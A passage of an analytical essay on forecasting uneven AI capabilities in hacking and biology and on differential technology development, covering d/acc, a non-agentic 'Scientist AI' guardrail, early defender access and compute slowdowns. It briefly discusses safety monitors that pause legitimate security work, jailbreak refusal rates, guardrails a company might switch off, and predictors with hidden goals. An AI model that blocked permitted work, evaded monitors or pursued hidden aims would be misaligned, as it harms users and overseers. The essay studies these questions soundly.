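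Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". So narrowing a forecast to one ability doesn't guarantee accuracy, even for specialists who designed the test. AISI had some warning, since it had reported earlier in the year that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

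The announcement also came later than the ability. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so a model capable of solving Zero Energy had probably existed for at least three months by then. The dates in the Metaculus questions include a similar delay, because they mark when somebody will have devised, tested and publicly announced a system. A developer using either kind of date should subtract some time for testing and publication.

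A forecast should also specify how much computing power testers may use. AISI has found that raising this limit for an agent changes how capable it appears and how fast the best models seem to improve. One team could record a milestone months before another by letting the model work longer.

Nor do models necessarily master tasks in the order that people expect. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* sorts challenges on real software and hardware by difficulty:

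| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the Easy ones than on the Hard ones. These results don't fit the expectation that models will master each level in turn. But neither model solved an Elite challenge, so a date for "expert hacking" also depends heavily on which expert's work the forecaster means.

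Even with these problems, the results were useful to people outside AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The Metaculus questions were open throughout, so a security manager waiting for one to resolve would have had no reason to act.

### How the two kinds of forecast go wrong

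Suppose a developer is preparing for two milestones and gives each a 50 percent chance of arriving within two years. The first is AI that can break into a well-defended network without help, and the second is AI that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

If the milestones are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If they always come together, it is 50 percent. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each milestone has an 80 percent chance if progress is fast and a 20 percent chance if it is slow, and the two are otherwise unrelated. Each still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of both is

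0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34 percent

| Within two years | Independent | Partly linked | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both milestones | 25% | 34% | 50% |
| Exactly one | 50% | 32% | 0% |
| Neither | 25% | 34% | 50% |
| The second, given that the first has happened | 50% | 68% | 100% |

If the developer defines AGI as reaching both milestones and waits for it before taking precautions, then in the partly linked case there is a 32 percent chance that one danger will have arrived while the developer is still waiting. The developer also couldn't use a forecast of AGI's arrival date, even a perfectly calibrated one, to decide whether to hire virologists or network specialists first.

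A developer with a list of two dates can make the opposite mistake of treating the milestones as independent. If it multiplies their probabilities, it will put the chance of facing both dangers at 25 percent when the true figure is 34 percent, and it may then hire a team that can handle only one emergency at a time. It will also fail to update its forecast when the first milestone arrives. Because the arrival is evidence that progress is fast, the developer should raise its estimate for the second milestone from 50 to 68 percent.

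The partly linked column is currently the best guide to hacking and biology, because Astra improved so unevenly in the two areas. A developer can allow for the partial link by forecasting the second milestone twice, once assuming the first has happened and once assuming it hasn't. This takes little extra work and shows the developer how much the first milestone should change its plans.

### Asking when things "get crazy"

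In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner argued that AI may remain very uneven for a long time, and suggested asking how crazy things will get, and how soon. One of her reasons is that it's hard to train models on work that a program can't check. Another is that models do better when someone can paste in everything they need to know, as with a codebase, than when the information is scattered among colleagues and outdated documents. She also notes that some settings involve opponents trying to fool the system, and that some work is partly physical.

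Toner therefore wants forecasters to pay attention to the order in which capabilities arrive, the time between them, and how intensively people can use each one. The order affects who gains power and who can respond, which affects how AI develops next. She compares this to mixing hot and cold fluid. The temperature will eventually even out, but what happens to any part of the fluid before then depends on the turbulence. None of this requires slow progress, and Toner thinks AI could still surpass people at most or all things in the long run.

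Toner's question focuses on effects people care about, and even someone who thinks the term AGI is meaningless can answer it. But it has the same weakness as AGI as a forecasting target, because nobody can say on what date things got crazy. She accepts that people could measure craziness in different ways. A government could make the question usable by choosing several measures in advance, such as the cost of cyberattacks or the unemployment rate among recent graduates, and deciding what it would do if each reached a certain level.

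Scenario writers instead forecast a sequence of milestones, each affecting the next. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, begins with a "superhuman coder" that can do the programming involved in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best people. A superhuman AI researcher follows, then a still more capable one, and finally superintelligence. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a related model that one METR researcher used to estimate the time until AI could do nearly all AI research.

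A forecaster can date each step by estimating how long human researchers would need without AI and dividing by how much AI speeds them up. Suppose two steps would each take people four years. If AI makes progress four times as fast during the first step and 16 times as fast during the second, the steps take 12 months and 3 months, or 15 months in total. If both speed-ups are half as large, the total is 30 months. The final date therefore depends heavily on the size of the speed-ups, which even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate only roughly.

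Forecasting milestones as a sequence avoids the mistake of treating related ones as independent. If the superhuman coder comes a year late, every later date moves too, so early results give forecasters a reason to revise the rest. But the method relies on getting the order right. If AI takes over nearly all the programming while people still have to choose which ideas to pursue, the first milestone could arrive on time without bringing the second much closer.

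## Which capabilities to advance first

A developer or funder that can forecast the order in which capabilities will arrive may also try to change it. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the idea of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Even a ban that nearly works offers little protection against something like a self-replicating weapon, because a single breach could be fatal. But people have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over which comes first. Bostrom therefore wanted to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

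In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments, funders and companies. They suggested looking at a group of technologies together and asking whether changing their relative timing would reduce a particular risk, as cleaner energy does for climate change. This requires anticipating a technology's effects and being able to alter when it arrives, and they concluded that both are sometimes possible.

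They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives older examples of each, and all three have rough equivalents in AI:

| Kind | What it does | Older example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon | Training a model to respect restrictions |
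| Defensive | Limits the damage from outside | Seat belts | AI that repairs software flaws |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Replacements for chemicals that damage the ozone layer | AI that answers questions but has no goals |

Sandberg warns that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and usually mixed. This is a serious problem for applying the approach to AI.

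### Why the argument needs separability

The case for differential development of AI has three premises:

- Some capabilities protect people more than they endanger them.
- People can advance those capabilities without advancing the dangerous ones equally.
- Having the protection early makes a real difference.

Suppose attackers will have a powerful new tool in ten months and defenders will have a defence against it in twelve. A project brings the defence forward by four months and, as a side effect, the attack by one. The defence now arrives in eight months, one month before the attack instead of two months after it. If all capabilities rise together, the same project brings both forward by four months. The defence still arrives two months late, and everyone has less time to prepare in other ways.

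A simple inequality gives the condition for the project to be worthwhile. Say that one unit of protective ability brings a benefit b and also raises a dangerous ability by ρ units, each of which does harm h. The project does more good than harm only if

b > ρh

If b = 1 and h = 3, then ρ must be below one third:

| Spillover (ρ) | Benefit minus harm (1 − 3ρ) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.7 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 |
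| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −2 |

Each unit of capability could well do more harm than good. In computer networks, for example, an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while the defender has to check for all of them.

The spillover ρ measures how one additional project to improve one ability affects another. It differs from the correlation between benchmark scores, such as Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, which reflects everything developers were doing at the time. Two abilities could be highly correlated across models even if a project to improve one would hardly affect the other. Training experiments are a better guide to ρ, and they have found strong spillover between some skills and very little between some bodies of knowledge.

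Capabilities have no natural unit, so the value of ρ depends on the scale used. If someone measures the dangerous ability in units twice as large, ρ halves and h doubles, but their product stays the same. A funder can therefore estimate the total harm from a project's side effects without choosing a unit.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that when AI is improving fast, a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in capability, and a small boost can change which of two capabilities arrives first. They don't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. For commercially attractive applications, the gain might be only weeks or months, because companies would soon have built them anyway.

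### What each proposal would advance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025) he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that does little harm. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, pocket testers detect the new virus in the air, and buildings already filter their air well. Open-source instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine within weeks.

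Most of the technologies in this story are not AI capabilities, which is an advantage. Better air filters don't help a model design a pathogen, so ρ is close to zero. Buterin also wants tools that work without anyone having to trust "the good guys (or good AIs)" to be in charge, since a central authority can itself cause a disaster. For AI, he favours tools that respond closely to their users over highly autonomous agents.

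Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, of the research organisation Forethought, would speed up AI applications that help people see problems coming, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, and ones that help rivals cooperate, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification. They would do the same for applications aimed at particular dangers, including AI that screens for dangerous pathogens, improves information security or does AI safety research. They suggest that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up such applications.

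These applications probably have very different values of ρ. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that a better negotiation tool does little to advance AI in general. Automating safety research is much riskier. A system that can design and run experiments to make models safer can probably also design and run experiments to make them more powerful, which could accelerate every dangerous ability. Forethought accepts that automating one area of research may help to automate others, and counts any resulting acceleration of AI as a downside to weigh against the benefit. The benefit could also be very large, because safety methods might otherwise fall behind the systems they are meant to control. In the inequality, b, ρ and h are all large, and nobody knows them well enough to be sure which side is greater.

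Protective tools can also do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could also start a race to extort people with credible threats.

### Intelligence without agency

Yoshua Bengio wants to separate understanding the world from acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two main parts. One generates theories to explain observed data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug will work, the system would estimate the chance and explain its reasoning, but it would not try to get the drug approved.

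LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea. According to LawZero, agency depends on what a system can do in the world, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. LawZero plans to limit the first two and raise only intelligence.

Training is supposed to keep goals out of the Scientist AI in two ways. The developers label the training data so that the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". It can then explain what people write without adopting their aims. They also never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. Rewarding an ordinary model for answers people like can teach it to flatter them, whereas the Scientist AI would get no reward for influencing anyone. A prediction can still change events, as when an election forecast affects turnout. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what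 would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

They think a Scientist AI could speed up research, help people build more intelligent AI safely, and act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm. If the operators had set a limit of one in a million and the estimate was one in a thousand, the system would block the action.

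LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way over many separate answers, and its training would penalise that. The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of it. LawZero is now working on such agents and has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

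A Scientist AI would be a substitute for systems that might escape control, but it could still be misused. An honest predictor with a deep understanding of biology would be very useful to someone making a pathogen, unless the developer also filtered its knowledge or restricted access. A Scientist AI would therefore still need separate thresholds and safeguards for weapons.

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would let people build AI with one or two of these properties, such as an expert system for a single science or a broad assistant that acts only on instructions. To support this, he proposes limits on computing power and stricter liability for systems with all three. The proposal resembles Drexler's model of bounded services, but Aguirre wants the law to enforce the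 bounds.

Bengio and colleagues mention similar ways to weaken an agent, such as narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions or letting it plan only a short way ahead. A developer can do most of this without removing any particular ability. But all three properties come in degrees, so a regulator would have to decide how much of each to allow. GPT-6 Astra has broad skills and can work on a hard problem for more than a day without help, so it already looks fairly strong on all three. Aguirre's approach might therefore hold back the leading companies' main product.

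### Ways to favour a capability without separating it in training

People can sometimes get most of the benefit of advancing capabilities separately even if the underlying model improves at everything. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list several methods, most of which affect how soon and how well people use a capability.

One way to advance some capabilities before others is to choose which data and tests to create. Developers improve models fastest at tasks they can score automatically, so a funder could pay for a benchmark in negotiation or for a collection of past decisions with the errors marked. In software, the funder could pay for exercises in which a model repairs a flaw without breaking the program, and leave out exercises in writing attacks. Some skill at attacking would probably improve anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that practice on one task can improve performance on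 others, and they recommend choosing measures with less of this spillover. They also note that learning algorithms, and usually model designs, are too general to favour one application.

Engineers can also advance a chosen capability through product design, by surrounding an existing model with software that divides up a task, gives the model the right tools and checks its work. For example, a biosecurity product might compare DNA orders with known threats, use a model to assess the doubtful ones and send any it flags to a person. The next model might make this software unnecessary, but building it could still be worthwhile if it helped during a dangerous period.

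Money can also go into helping organisations adopt defensive tools. A hospital may fail to use a good tool because it has no one to install it, doesn't trust the supplier or can't share its data. Solving those problems makes protection more effective without making any model more capable. Similarly, a company that has automated some of its research can choose how much of its computing power to use for defensive research.

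The inequality can allow for adoption. If people put only a share a of the protective ability to use, the condition becomes

ab > ρh

With b = 1 and h = 3 as before, and a quarter of the ability in use, ρ must be below one twelfth. Raising adoption to a half would double the spillover a funder could accept. For an ability that developers will build anyway, spending on adoption may do more good than spending on further training.

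### Early access for defenders

A developer can also give a new capability to defenders before releasing it to everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Limiting access reduced the number of people who could misuse the model, though it did not make the model itself less dangerous.

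Epoch AI found that companies using the model reported many more software flaws, although they were also spending more on looking for them. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maintainers fix it, and they may not be able to keep up with what AI finds.

Once software maintainers have more reports than they can handle, AI that writes and tests repairs is much more useful than AI that finds more flaws, and so is money for more maintainers. Suppose AI finds 1,000 serious flaws, maintainers can fix 40 a week, and attackers will have a similar model in 12 weeks. Maintainers will fix 480 in that time and leave 520 open. If a better model finds 2,000 flaws, they will still fix only 480, whereas doubling the number they can fix each week would raise the total to 960.

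Users also have to install a repair before it protects them. Attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw, and a model such as Astra can sometimes turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack. Users who are slow to update may briefly be in more danger than before the repair was published.

OpenAI took a similar approach when it limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It announced in September that it would then expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. Astra had already produced one modest defensive result. During an evaluation, it found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began reporting both to the maintainers. The announcement includes no figures for flaws that defenders have fixed.

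OpenAI expected its safeguards to hinder defenders more at first than it ultimately intended. Its monitors may pause or stop legitimate security work, and sometimes work with no obvious connection to security. In return, Astra is harder to misuse. It refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

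The main spillover risk of early access is leakage, since a defender's account might fall into the wrong hands or a vetted user might turn out to be an attacker. Letting in more defenders increases both the benefit and the chance of a leak, so a developer has to decide how far to widen access. The largest companies are the easiest to vet, but small hospitals and volunteer maintainers may need the help more. Early access also conflicts with Buterin's preference for decentralised protection, because a private company decides who counts as a defender.

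The head start can also be short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in hacking tests by May, about a month after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Anthropic could restrict its own model but could not control when a rival would catch up. Early access therefore works best for repairs that defenders can finish in weeks, and much less well for replacing old equipment across an industry.

### Dual use and the difficulty of predicting effects

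Many protective abilities are also dangerous. Finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and a model that predicts which mutations will escape a vaccine could help someone choose those mutations. Bostrom called developments that help offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless responsible countries make them first. On that view, getting better at finding software flaws gives no lasting advantage by itself.

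Predictions about who will benefit are often wrong. Sandberg recounts that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, expected it to make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that didn't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

Supporters of differential development can reply that the later steps in defence are often less dual-use than the early ones. Finding a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, but a well-tested repair mostly helps defenders once installed. Screening DNA orders also gives an attacker little. Sandberg adds that people often disagree about whether a technology is good overall, but disagree less about what would make it safer. This reply supports a fairly narrow list of projects, and is much less convincing for broad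 skills such as scientific reasoning or automated research, because their dangerous and protective uses require almost the same ability.

### Competition towards general agents

If Gwern is right about the economic advantage of agents, a firm that sold only bounded tools would lose business to one that sold agents. Bostrom's original argument strengthens this objection to Aguirre, since it started from the premise that any technology with large commercial potential is hard to stop.

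Sandberg's review of past bans found none that was completely effective, but it suggests that restrictions tend to succeed when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Training a leading AI model requires huge data centres, which makes it easier to restrict. But demand for AI is immense, and several companies and countries make the decisions.

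Under competition, companies may be more willing to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail for their agents than as a replacement for them. A company could keep selling its agents and add the guardrail to prevent expensive accidents. The guardrail would still have to understand the agents' actions well enough to recognise harmful ones, so its capabilities would need to keep pace with theirs. It would also slow the agents down, so a company in a hurry might set a permissive limit or switch it off.

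Laws could change what companies find profitable. Nielsen (2024) describes the task as bringing a liberal society's institutions, including the market, into line with differential development. Buterin's first choice is legal liability for people who use, supply or develop an AI that does harm. He also suggests making owners of computers or other equipment liable if an AI takes over the equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A bank or hospital would then have a reason to pay for better security before an attack. This could increase demand for defence without requiring regulators to decide which AI systems are too general. Buterin concedes, however, that liability would do little about militaries.

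A charity may achieve very little by paying for a profitable protective tool that companies would build anyway. Forethought recommends choosing tools that the market neglects, or work that automation can't speed up quickly, such as experiments that depend on living organisms. Treaty verification seems a better choice on these grounds than a general coding assistant that also finds bugs.

### Whether only a general slowdown would help

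Someone who thinks capabilities rise together may conclude that selective development can't work and that general progress has to slow. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but it thinks they can delay it long enough for the world to prepare.

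One clear advantage of a general slowdown is that it can work even if capabilities are inseparable. Suppose an AI-enabled attack will be possible in 10 months, an AI defence in 12, and a defence that doesn't depend on AI, such as replacing insecure equipment, in 15. If AI progress runs at half speed, the attack becomes possible in 20 months and the AI defence in 24. The gap between them grows from two months to four, but the new equipment is ready five months before the attack instead of five months after it.

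The example also shows why a slowdown should be combined with selective development. The extra months help only if somebody uses them to replace the equipment, and the slowdown also delays useful AI. Buterin said that the most compelling criticism of his earlier writing came from people who expected AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that defensive projects would not be ready in time unless governments also slowed the dangerous work.

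In response, Buterin described what he would support if liability proved too weak. Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips might need fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, and the same signatures would have to cover every device, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. He would not restrict consumer hardware. Such a system would have little effect on developers until an emergency, but countries would have to agree on it and install the hardware well in advance.

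Forethought also supports slowing dangerous developments, but considers this less promising than speeding up protective ones. One organisation can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas a slowdown fails if a single well-funded competitor carries on. This is a good reason for a small charity to build tools, but a weaker one for a government that can regulate the few companies able to train the largest models.

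In a 2002 paper, Bostrom argued the other way. He listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with many other dangers and people would have to face its own risks eventually. Sandberg describes a more cautious version, in which the world is already vulnerable and each year of delay adds to the risk from other causes. Suppose those causes carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, which superintelligence would eliminate. A ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from superintelligence by more than that, for example from 10 percent to 8. The real numbers are unknown, but delay is better if people use the time well and the danger from AI is much larger than the background risk.
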